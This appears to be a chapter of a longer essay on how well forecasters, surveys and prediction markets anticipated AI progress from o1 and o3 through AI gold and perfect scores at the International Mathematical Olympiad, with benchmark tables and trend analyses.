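Less than eleven months after AI Impacts closed its 2023 survey, OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first *reasoning model*. A reasoning model is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Older models could also write out their steps, but they had learned to do so mostly by imitating human text. In reinforcement learning, a model typically tries a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training strengthens the reasoning that led to correct ones. OpenAI did not publish its exact training method, but its *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 learned to notice its own mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and drop an approach that wasn't working.

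The table compares the preview and the full version with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from earlier that year, at one attempt per problem.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, an exam for the best US high-school mathematicians | 9% | 45% | 74% |
| MATH | 60% | 86% | 95% |
| GPQA Diamond, expert-level science questions | 51% | 73% | 77% |
| Codeforces programming contests, rank among human competitors | 11th percentile | 62nd | 89th |

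(The text of OpenAI's announcement lists GPT-4o's AIME score as 12% instead of 9%.) The gains were much smaller elsewhere. GPT-4o already scored 88% on MMLU, so o1 could add only a few points. On some language tasks, human judges did not prefer o1-preview's answers to GPT-4o's.

OpenAI also published two charts showing that o1's AIME score rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more thinking time per question. This was a public hint that larger gains would follow, much like the AlexNet team's remark about waiting for faster graphics chips. But the charts plotted scores against computing power, not dates, so they gave no indication of when those gains would come.

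### Talk of a slowdown

Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, recall much discussion at the end of 2024 about whether AI was hitting a wall. The idea had some basis. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single scale of model ability that the research group Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks. GPT-4 scored 126.2 on it in March 2023, and the best model 13 months later scored only 127.6. The index did not exist at the time, but people who used the models had noticed the slow progress. In June 2024 a freelance journalist wrote that models had improved only marginally since GPT-4 and predicted that the next generation would disappoint.

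The description was fair, but the forecast was badly timed. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 130 that month, and o1-mini, a smaller version of o1, reached 136.6 in September. The journalist withdrew the forecast in *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?* The same piece notes that the *New York Times*, *Wired*, the *Wall Street Journal* and Bloomberg all had headlines suggesting that progress was slowing on the day after OpenAI announced o1's successor. *We are in a new paradigm of AI progress* describes a similar change of mind by a writer who had expected AI to keep improving, but more slowly than in the dozen years since AlexNet.

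Part of the confusion was that people were debating both whether training ever larger models on ever more text was bringing smaller returns and whether AI as a whole was slowing down. Someone could have been right that returns were shrinking but wrong that AI was slowing down, because developers had found something else to scale.

### o3's results in December 2024

OpenAI announced o3 on December 20, 2024. (It skipped the name o2.) Two of the results attracted particular attention.

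FrontierMath is a set of several hundred original problems that typically take expert mathematicians hours or days. Before o3, the best score was 2%, and o1-preview and GPT-4o each scored 1%. OpenAI reported that o3 scored about 25%. OpenAI had paid for the test and had access to the problems and solutions, apart from 50 that Epoch AI held back. Epoch AI later measured o3's best score at 18.7%, which is still about nine times the old record. However, around a quarter of the problems are at undergraduate level, so a score of 25% does not imply that o3 could do research mathematics.

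ARC-AGI consists of puzzles that most people find easy. Each shows a few colored grids before and after a transformation, and the program has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Language models had taken four years to get from 0% (GPT-3) to 5% (GPT-4o), according to *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) by ARC Prize, the organization behind the test. An early version of o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. ARC Prize wrote that "all intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated".

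Language models were a poor guide to what programs in general could do on this test. At their earlier pace of 1.25 points a year, a gain of 70.7 points would have taken 57 years. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest that raised the best score from 33% to 55.5% that year. At that pace, the best score would have reached o3's 75.7% about eleven months later. This comparison is rough because the contest used a different set of hidden puzzles. A large combination of the contest's cheap entries could reach 81%.

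OpenAI had also trained o3 on three-quarters of the public practice puzzles, and ARC Prize did not get to test a version without this training. The higher score cost about $4,560 per puzzle, while a person would do one for $5. Still, on December 5 Chollet and colleagues had described the test as unbeaten. Fifteen days later o3 passed their 85% target, though at a cost far above the public leaderboard's $10,000 limit.

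### Forecasts before and after o3

AI Digest, a website that publishes explainers about AI, had opened a forecasting survey on November 30. Binksmith and colleagues, who ran it, asked participants to predict the best FrontierMath score by the end of 2025. The best score turned out to be 40.7%. Epoch AI found that the median forecast from before the o3 announcement was about 30 points too low, which puts it at roughly 11%. So o3 passed the forecast a year early, less than three weeks after the survey opened.

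These respondents had little evidence to base a forecast on. FrontierMath was only weeks old, so there was no trend to extrapolate, and the first reasoning model had done no better on it than GPT-4o. The best clue was o1's improvement on the AIME, which suggested that models might improve on harder mathematics next.

Traders on Manifold could bet play money on the same question. The answers in Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* were ranges of scores, and the top range was 30% to 100%. Whoever set up the market evidently didn't think anyone would need to distinguish between scores above 30%. Manifold then opened a replacement with finer ranges because AI had "already exceeded expectations". At one point before the replacement closed, traders gave a 57% chance to a score under 35% and only 9% to the correct range, 40% to 45%.

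Other forecasters predicted scores that were too high. Survey responses submitted after the announcement were about 10 points too high on FrontierMath. In May 2025 the Epoch AI researcher who later reviewed the survey expected a score clearly above 50%, and has since blamed this on updating too much on o3. In Manifold's *What will be o3's score on FrontierMath?*, traders bet on the score OpenAI would report once the model was on sale. At one point they gave only a 6% chance to a score below 30%, although OpenAI's earlier figure was about 25%. The market resolved to "less than 30%" in May 2025, which gives the 6% forecast a Brier score of 0.88 if it is treated as a yes-or-no forecast. The market was small, with 18 traders at the time, but Metaculus forecasters may have made the same error after AlphaGo's first two wins against Lee Sedol.

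### A jump and a change of slope

One new test can't show whether AI progress in general sped up, but the ECI covers many. It assumes that a model's score on a test depends on the gap between the model's ability *C* and the test's difficulty *D*:

*expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))*

Here *a* is how sharply the test separates weaker models from stronger ones. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimate all the abilities and difficulties together, so they can compare models that were never run on the same test. They assume nothing about how ability changes over time, so any bend in the trend has to come from the scores.

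Epoch AI found that two joined lines fit the best score at each date from December 2021 to December 2025 better than one straight line. The best score rose by 8.3 points a year before April 8, 2024, and by 15.5 points a year afterwards. The evidence is good but not overwhelming, since it rests on 17 record-setting models. When the data were repeatedly resampled, two lines fit better than one between 80% and 90% of the time. The 90% range for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the range for the date of the break is March 2023 to August 2024.

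Using data from September 2026, Epoch AI later fitted separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models. The best non-reasoning models gained 6 points a year from GPT-4 until GPT-4.5 in February 2025, while the best reasoning models have gained 14 a year. When o1-preview came out, the reasoning line was already 4.7 points higher, which is about nine months of progress at the non-reasoning rate. Progress therefore jumped as well as sped up, but the jump was much smaller than the ten years of progress that AI Impacts requires for a "substantial" one.

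Another company soon made a similar jump. R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, triggered a sell-off in technology shares in January 2025. It scored 139.7 on the ECI, between o1-preview and o1. o3 stands out less on the ECI than on FrontierMath. The version that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored 147.1, only 1.3 points above the reasoning line for that date. If the December version was equally good, it was about five months ahead of the line when OpenAI announced it. The best reasoning models were still close to that line in June 2026.

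METR's time horizon, the length of tasks that a model completes half the time, also grew faster. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's first paper on the measure, extended the seven-month doubling trend and projected that models would reach tasks that take a person a month between mid-2028 and mid-2030. It added that they could get there as soon as early 2027 if the faster trend of 2024–2025 continued. This was the first published hint that growth had sped up, but METR's headline doubling time remained seven months.

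In January 2026 METR revised its set of tasks and published new doubling times in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (old estimates for models before 2023) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The doubling time of METR's time horizon is often said to have fallen from seven months to about four. The exact figures are 196 and 131 days. Nearly half of the drop comes from leaving out the years before 2023. The rest comes from the new tasks, which lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks are better but measure something slightly different. Only 5 of the 31 longest tasks have completion times measured with people, and METR estimated the others.

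A doubling time of 196 days multiplies the time horizon by 3.6 in a year, one of 131 days by 7, and one of 89 days by 17. The choice of starting year therefore matters much more than any uncertainty about a single model. Epoch AI analyzed the older METR data and found a smaller speed-up of 40%, with a break in the trend in October 2024.

### How long it took to notice

The table measures the recognition lag in two ways because the estimated break dates are very uncertain. The third column counts from Epoch AI's estimated break date for each measure (April 2024 for the ECI and October 2024 for the time horizon). The last column counts from the release of o1-preview on September 12, 2024.

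| Publication | Date | Lag from estimated break | Lag from o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's paper mentions a faster recent trend | March 2025 | 5 months | 6 months |
| Epoch AI fits two lines to the ECI | December 17, 2025, at the earliest | at least 20 months | at least 15 months |
| METR publishes its revised doubling times | January 29, 2026 | about 15 months | 16 months |
| Epoch AI compares four measures | April 16, 2026 | 24 months | 19 months |

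(Epoch AI's two-line analysis includes a model from December 17, 2025, so it cannot be older than that.)

Most of this delay came from building the measures. METR first published the time horizon in March 2025, and the paper on the ECI's method is from December 2025. Noisy data also contributed. In early 2025 METR had only a handful of models from the fast period, too few for a cautious analyst to replace a six-year trend.

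Forecasters who relied on the long trend were slow to adjust even after that. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a forecast of the longest time horizon at the end of 2026. The seven-month doubling time implied a little under 20 hours, and the forecaster raised this to 24 in case the recent trend was faster. Anthropic then released Claude Opus 4.6, which had a time horizon of about 12 hours, only two and a half months after its predecessor. The predecessor's time horizon was 5.3 hours on the new tasks. Doubling every 131 days from there would have given about 45 hours by the end of the year, above the forecaster's 80th percentile of 40.

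The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had already allowed for some of the acceleration by assuming a doubling time of 5.5 months. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo cut this to 4 months and Eli Lifland to 4.5, partly because of METR's revision. Along with other changes, the shorter doubling time moved Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028.

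By contrast, people forecasting particular tests adjusted almost immediately. The AI Digest survey closed a month after the o3 announcement, and the later responses were already much higher. These forecasters had a simpler task, since anyone can see a new record on FrontierMath, while a change in the slope of a trend only becomes visible after several more models.

### Did reasoning models cause it?

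Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared how well eight types of curve predicted later data on four measures. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best on three of them: the ECI, the time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. The reasoning line was two to three times as steep. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the data don't establish that the change was sudden.

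The estimated break date of April 2024 is about what one would expect if the real change came in September, when people outside OpenAI could first use a reasoning model. Even the late end of the 90% range falls in August, but Epoch AI's first analysis required the two lines to meet. If ability jumps and then keeps rising faster, joined lines can only fit the jump by starting the steeper line too early. Epoch AI's later fit gives a sense of how large this effect could be. Extended backwards, its reasoning line crosses its non-reasoning line in early February 2024, seven months before o1-preview.

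A better reason to doubt that reasoning models deserve all the credit is that other models were improving too. The best non-reasoning score rose by only 1.4 points from March 2023 to April 2024 (1.3 points a year), then by 10 points in less than eleven months (11 points a year), a change hidden by the average of 6 points a year. These figures are shaky, since GPT-4's score has a 90% range of more than nine points and any year after such a strong model might look flat. But in METR's first estimates, a non-reasoning model also kept up. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a time horizon of about 30 minutes, compared with 22 for o1-preview, although the ranges overlap heavily.

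Epoch AI notes that developers made several changes within a few months. They used more reinforcement learning after the initial training, gave models more computing power for each answer, and taught them to write out long reasoning. The additional reinforcement learning could have helped models that don't reason at length, so "reasoning models" is probably best understood as a label for all three changes together.

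The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives models five attempts to submit working machine-learning code, without outside tools. Epoch AI suggests this is because developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on this kind of work. The other three measures consist largely of mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning is easiest. If that explanation is right, progress may not have sped up in areas where answers are hard to check. But WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it could easily fail to show a real change.

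Critics argue instead that the measures themselves changed. From 2024 onwards, benchmark developers released many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. Reasoning models do best at these tasks, so adding the tests to the ECI would have favored them. The newer tests also tend to separate models more sharply, and the ECI can compare them with older tests only by assuming that the same S-shaped curve fits every test.

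The time horizon could have a similar fault. METR assumes that the chance of completing a task depends on how long it takes a person (*t*) and on the model's time horizon (*h*):

*chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)*

The chance of success is 50% when *t* equals *h*, and METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the horizon for 80% success as *h* × (¼)^(1/β). The curve has the same S-shape as the ECI's, with the logarithm of task length as the difficulty. Each model has a single β for all tasks, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. But METR's shortest tasks are single steps from one collection, while most of the longer ones come from another and require many steps in a row. As with the ten-step problem in the discussion of marking rules, a small gain on each step produces a large gain on the whole task. If models moved from the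 first collection to the second around 2024, steady improvement would look like acceleration. The two bends would then not be independent evidence, and WeirdML would show no bend because it is a single test.

This is a serious objection to the change of slope, but not to the jump. GPT-4o scored 9% and o1 scored 74% on the same AIME exam, and no choice of scale can account for that difference. The claim that progress has since been about twice as fast assumes that a point on the ECI represents the same amount of improvement in 2025 as in 2023, and nobody has an independent way to check that. WeirdML's straight line does not show which explanation is right, since both predict it. A large, varied set of tests that stayed the same from 2022 to 2026 would help, but most tests from 2022 were too easy for the models of 2025.

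### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The complete AI Digest survey drew 421 respondents, who could skip any question. They were mostly followers of AI Digest and of AI researchers online. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, compared with 2047 in AI Impacts' survey. The table gives their median forecasts for the end of 2025 and the results Epoch AI reports.

| Question | When asked | Median forecast | Outcome |
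|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems; an expert's solution scores 1) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, then 24% with o3 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

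On the tests, this is a much better record than that of Steinhardt's contest in 2021. But the survey was open for 20 days before the o3 announcement and 31 days after it, so many people answered when o3's results were already public. It therefore mostly tests forecasting after a jump. The difference is clearest on FrontierMath, where the near-perfect median of 40% combines early answers that were about 30 points too low with later ones that were about 10 points too high. With a different mix of early and late respondents, the same opinions could have produced a median anywhere from about 11% to 50%.

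The other misses had more ordinary causes. The organizers told respondents that the best Cybench score was 35%, unaware that a US government institute had already measured o1 at 45%. Respondents expected a gain of 27 points, and adding that to the correct figure would have given 72% and halved the error. Some respondents also thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test. The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high, perhaps because respondents expected scores to climb quickly to the maximum. OpenAI had reported 71.7% for o3 on this test, but Binksmith and colleagues did not count that score because the model had five attempts at each problem.

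Respondents could also give a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. On each of the five tests, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained it, close to the intended 80%. Respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 were no more accurate than the rest, so accuracy in forecasting next year's test scores does little to show whose long-range timeline is correct.

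Forecasts about the effects of AI were worse, with some too high and others too low. The median respondent expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did. Respondents also gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Epoch AI counted all three as having happened, which gives a Brier score of 0.26, about the same as forecasting 50% each time. The weapons result is debatable, because OpenAI replaced its rating system in April 2025 and Binksmith and colleagues had planned to leave that question unresolved. Without that question, the score is 0.14.

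The revenue forecast was the largest miss, and only 58% of the 80% ranges contained the outcome. The $4.7 billion baseline was again out of date, as it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The correct figure for the end of the year was about $6.4 billion. Applying the median forecast's 3.4-fold growth to that figure gives about $22 billion, which would have removed roughly 40% of the error. The rest came from underestimating growth. Many respondents who explained their answers expected revenue to double or triple as it had before, but it grew 4.8-fold.

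## Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, 2025

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for high-school students. Contestants work alone with pen and paper on three problems a day for two days, with four and a half hours each day. Each problem is worth seven points, so a perfect score is 42. Contestants must write full proofs, which are much harder to mark than the numerical answers on the AIME, which a computer can check. On July 19, 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental reasoning model had scored 35 points, the minimum for a gold medal that year. Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later.

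A tournament, two well-known researchers, a forecasting platform and several markets all made numerical forecasts of nearly the same event, in some cases years ahead. For AlexNet and ChatGPT, most of the surviving forecasts are about something else. The Olympiad forecasts still differed slightly in their conditions, and those differences decided whether the July 2025 results counted.

### From silver to gold

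In July 2024, DeepMind scored 28 points, one short of gold, with two specialized systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2. The programmer Simon Willison recounts that people first translated the problems by hand into a formal language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The systems solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on the others, far longer than the contest allows.

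Google's and OpenAI's 2025 models read the original problems and wrote ordinary proofs within the time limit, without the internet or other tools. Both solved the first five problems and failed on the sixth. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) puts their score at the 92nd percentile of the human contestants. Only Google had officially entered, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). IMO graders marked Google's proofs, while OpenAI had three former medalists mark its own.

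The mathematician Terence Tao warned against simple comparisons of such results, because students who might not even win bronze under normal conditions could reliably win gold if they had several days per problem, or if their team leader submitted only the best of six attempts. Google had also given its model a collection of good solutions to other problems and some general hints, and OpenAI disclosed few details of its method. This makes it hard to rank the two models against each other or against students. That difficulty matters less for judging the forecasts, because the main forecasting questions limited a system's time but not its computing power.

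### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Its questions included the year an AI would win IMO gold and the best scores on three tests: MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, which has questions about long passages of text. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

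| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| IMO gold in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

The experts gave each outcome between two and four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. Multiplying these ratios would give odds of about 65 to 1 that the experts understood AI progress better, but only if the four outcomes were independent. Better training methods raised scores on all four, so they should count as closer to one or two questions than four.

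The experts' advantage also disappears across all 38 resolved questions. The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance.

The experts' success on AI may have come partly from general optimism about their own field rather than special insight into it. Experts on both AI and climate technology expected faster progress than superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, but the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tons that year,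 but the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million.

The two simple rules that beat individual forecasters over the whole tournament did not help on the Olympiad question. Predicting no change would have been wrong, and the trend could not be extrapolated because no AI had a record of IMO scores in 2022.

### Christiano and Yudkowsky

In November 2021, two months after arguing about AlphaGo, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky looked for a concrete disagreement and settled on the IMO. Christiano recorded their forecasts in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* in February 2022. He gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold in at least one IMO from 2022 to 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%.

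Christiano's first instinct had been that an AI could not win gold by 2025. He raised his estimate after looking at real problems and medal thresholds. Some Olympiad problems that are hard for people are easy for machines, including much of geometry and some kinds of inequalities and equations. An AI could therefore win gold without being able to solve the hardest problems if the problems suited it in any of the four years. He gave 4% to an AI solving the hardest problem in any of those years, and about 20% to a bronze or silver.

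He thought that if an AI won gold, it would most likely be a fairly traditional theorem prover, in a year when 28 points or fewer were enough. In 2025, he looked back in comments on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* and estimated that such a system would win gold in 10–20% of years. If one had existed for all four contests, it would have had a 34–59% chance of winning at least one gold. So most of the doubt behind his 8% must have been about whether anyone would build such a system in time.

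Yudkowsky gave less detail. He saw nothing in Christiano's view of the world that ruled out a shocking headline about theorem proving, followed by another a year later. That is roughly what happened in 2024 and 2025. But he also said he would want to look at any existing measurements before putting the probability much above 16%, so he was not confidently predicting success.

Yudkowsky and Christiano agreed on how much the outcome should count. Yudkowsky had given gold a 16% probability and Christiano 8%, so Yudkowsky would earn log₂(0.16 ÷ 0.08), or one bit, of credit if it happened. If it didn't, Christiano would earn log₂(0.92 ÷ 0.84), or about an eighth of a bit. One bit is modest, since it only doubles the odds in favor of the person who earns it. Christiano thought even this might be too much, because neither of them had considered the question carefully.

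The result is limited evidence for two other reasons. Yudkowsky had picked the topic because he strongly disagreed with Christiano about it, so it was not a random sample of Christiano's forecasts. Christiano also wrote in advance that a gold medal would be little evidence about the value of extrapolating trends, because there was almost no trend to extrapolate. He still expected a win to raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff" (a very abrupt rise in AI ability) from 30% to about 50%.

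His account of what machines would find difficult was better than his headline number. DeepMind's formal systems came within a point of gold in 2024 in much the way he had described. Neither company solved the sixth problem in 2025, a hard one in combinatorics, so the event to which he gave 4% did not happen. His mistake was not expecting language models to become good enough at writing proofs to win gold without solving it. Shortly before the 2025 contest, he judged that public progress in AI mathematics since 2021 had been near the 90th percentile of his expectations.

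One participant in the 2022 discussion believed that most people in deep learning would go higher than 16%. Nobody surveyed them, and Alexander Wei, who announced OpenAI's gold, later turned out to be a counterexample. At the request of his PhD adviser, Jacob Steinhardt, Wei had predicted in 2021 that the best score on MATH would be 30% in July 2025, and he thought everyone else was too optimistic.

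### The markets get warmer, then colder

Manifold's play-money market on the Christiano–Yudkowsky forecast opened in February 2022, and one trader soon bet the price down from 58% to 40%. Neither figure deserves much credit for looking better than the 2.3% that superforecasters gave a few months later. The market was new, and anyone who thought the price was badly wrong would have had to tie up their play money for more than three years to profit from it.

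DeepMind's silver-level result had a much clearer effect, with a recognition lag close to zero. The price seems to have risen by 20 points on a leaked report, which the publisher then retracted, and by 30 points on the announcement itself. It soon stood at 69%, so it had probably been between 20% and 40% before the leak.

By early 2025, after OpenAI announced o3, Manifold traders had pushed the price to about 85%. It then fell for months. In the days before the gold medals, it was lower than a year earlier, although AI had improved a great deal in between.

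| Forecaster | Date | Chance of gold by 2025 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Nov 2021 | 8% | 0.85 |
| Yudkowsky | Nov 2021 | 16% | 0.71 |
| Manifold | Feb 2022 | 40% | 0.36 |
| Tournament superforecasters | Jun–Oct 2022 | 2.3% | 0.95 |
| Tournament domain experts | Jun–Oct 2022 | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| Manifold, after the silver-level result | Jul 2024 | 69% | 0.10 |
| Manifold | early 2025 | 85% | 0.02 |
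| Manifold | by Jul 12, 2025 | 45% | 0.30 |
| Manifold, just before OpenAI's announcement | Jul 2025 | about 40% | 0.36 |

(The "about 40%" comes from a commenter in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* (2025). Another trader remembered a price of 26%, perhaps from a different market.)

Poor results from public models were one reason for the fall. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested leading models on full proofs for the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, because tests like the AIME check only the final number. The models scored below 5%. A related project, *MathArena* (2025), tests models on new contests as soon as the problems come out, so that the answers can't be in the training data. It published its IMO results just before OpenAI's announcement. Gold required 83% of the points. The best public model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, got about 31%, and xAI's Grok 4 got 12%.

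These tests were careful and gave much better evidence than the companies' marketing. But they measured systems the public could use, and the question was about the best system anyone had. Forecasters had faced the same problem with AlphaGo, which improved by about 600 Elo points in private before it played Lee Sedol.

The public scores were also rising quickly, though they were still low. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 25% on the USA Olympiad less than two weeks after the contest, and by May Google was reporting 49% for a version it had not released. A straight line from below 5% in late March through 49% in May reaches 83% around the start of July. This extrapolation is unreliable because it uses so few points, especially since they come from different models, but it would have been more accurate than the market.

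Traders also lowered the price because they heard no news of any company attempting the contest. In the final days, the lack of news was very weak evidence, because companies cooperating with the IMO had met its representatives on July 16 and agreed to announce nothing until July 28. The IMO later let Google announce earlier. OpenAI was not part of the agreement and said it had waited only for the closing ceremony. After OpenAI's announcement, the price jumped to 93%.

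Some forecasters did better than the crowd. In Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* (2025), published before the contest, Greg Burnham noted that AlphaProof had already solved four of the six problems in 2024 and that the best public models could solve two of six on the USA Olympiad. He gave AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold, nearly all of it from the possibility that the contest would include at most one hard combinatorics problem.

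The contest turned out as Burnham predicted, except that general-purpose language models won the medals rather than a specialized theorem prover. The difference matters to anyone using the medals as evidence about AI in general, because a specialized theorem prover can't do much besides prove theorems.

Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that luck played a large part. The five problems that the models solved were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than any they had solved. One commenter calculated from difficulty ratings that the third problem had only an 8% chance of being so easy. Both companies might have missed gold if it had been harder, although the gold threshold would probably have fallen too. A price of 40% in July was therefore more reasonable than it looks now, though it is harder to defend if 85% was reasonable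 in the winter.

### What counted as a gold medal

At one point, a trader on Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad* noticed that the chance of gold was 30% on real-money markets and 70% on Manifold. Another trader suggested that the real-money markets were about open-source AI, which probably explains much of the gap.

In 2020, Quanta Magazine described the IMO Grand Challenge, whose founders included Daniel Selsam of Microsoft Research, as an attempt to train an AI that could win gold. Its rules required the developer to make the AI open source before the first day of the contest. Yudkowsky called this requirement a "foolish little real-world obstacle" and forecast only whether an AI would be able to win gold. The AIMO Prize, a $10 million fund that the trading firm XTX Markets launched in November 2023, also requires winners to share their work publicly.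 It awards its main prize only for performance in a competition it has approved.

Polymarket and Kalshi both used these two projects to decide their contracts. OpenAI and Google had kept their models private, so neither could meet the rules.

| Question | Decisive condition | Did the July 2025 results count? |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano–Yudkowsky forecast and main Manifold market | built before the contest; formal or ordinary proofs; 4.5 hours a day | yes |
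| Manifold, public access | people outside the company can run the AI | no |
| Metaculus, open source | the AI is open source | no |
| Polymarket | the Grand Challenge or AIMO Prize recognizes the win | traders priced "yes" at 0.1 cents |

Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) resolved to "no" ten days after OpenAI's announcement. Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025* shows that 929 Polymarket traders exchanged about $1 million on whether "any AI" would win gold by the end of the year. The last trades valued "no" at 99.9 cents, even though the president of the IMO had confirmed Google's gold-medal score months earlier. Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?* required verification from the Grand Challenge committee and XTX Markets, which its title doesn't mention. These prices would have misled anyone who took them as the probability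 of gold-level ability, both before the contest and after it.

Metaculus forecasters also answered the open-source question, *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal*. In autumn 2024, their median was July 2026, with a 25% chance of a date before March 2025 and a 25% chance of one after October 2028. On July 4, 2025, the median was June 21, 2026, and after the two gold medals it was August 15, 2026. The forecast barely moved because the medals did not settle the question, so the small change is not evidence of a slow reaction.

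Forecasts on a Metaculus question about publicly available language models were closer to the outcome. Metaculus' *In what year will the XTX AI International Math Olympiad main prize* (2023) lists that question's median on July 4, 2025 as January 10, 2026. The forecasters therefore gave a little under 50% to a public model winning gold by the end of 2025. Requiring a public model made the question's condition harder to meet than Manifold's, so its forecasters were probably somewhat more optimistic than Manifold's traders about AI's mathematical ability. The same page gives yearly probabilities for the AIMO Prize that add up to almost 109%, which suggests that nobody checked them closely.

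Under Christiano's terms, a formal proof counted as long as translating the problem into formal language gave no help that a human contestant would have found useful, so a faster AlphaProof could have won. There was no partial credit. A system could write many candidate proofs but had to choose one to submit.

Traders argued for longer about whether a new model's solutions to the 2024 problems would count. Christiano ruled this out in early 2025. He said he would have given 10% instead of 8% if companies could have attempted the 2025 problems until the end of the year, and a much higher probability if they could have used any past contest. Manifold resolved the market to "yes" on December 9, after Christiano had conceded.

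### Perfect scores in 2026

AI went from gold to full marks in a year. At the July 2026 contest in Shanghai, a model from the social media company RedNote, also known as Xiaohongshu, solved all six problems. *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that the model, dots-note-3.0, was the smallest of three in its family and still in testing. Huawei's system also scored the full 42 points, and *Agent全球首次满分攻克IMO赛题，华为小艺数学推理能力新跃迁* (2026) quotes the IMO president's confirmation.

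Only seven of the 666 human contestants had perfect scores, according to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. ШІ вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026). The organizers gave companies the problems after the students finished, and RedNote said the rules banned any human help during the test. An investor at Menlo Ventures then tried the problems on four other systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and reported 42 points for each. His test was unofficial, but it suggests that the two Chinese companies were not far ahead of everyone else.

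RedNote promised to make its model open source "in the near future". The Grand Challenge's rules require the release to come before the contest, so that is too late. Struct's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026* shows traders paying 82 cents in June for a new Polymarket contract with the same terms as the old one. If Polymarket applies those terms literally, even a perfect score may not be enough for it to pay out.

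## Share prices and interest rates since ChatGPT

The Olympiad contracts on Polymarket had badly chosen terms, but at least they were about AI. A share in a chipmaker is a claim on the company's profits. If it will pay $5 next year, the payments will grow by a fraction *g* every year after that, and investors want a yearly return of *k*, the share is worth

*price = 5 ÷ (k − g)*

If investors require a 10% return and expect 5% growth, the share price is $100. If better AI leads them to expect 7% growth, the price rises to $167. But if better AI also raises the required return to 12%, the price goes back to $100, and anyone watching only the share price would conclude that nothing had happened.

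### Nvidia after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Nvidia made most of the chips that developers used to train and run such models, so its shares were an obvious way to bet on them. (The prices below are from before later share splits.)

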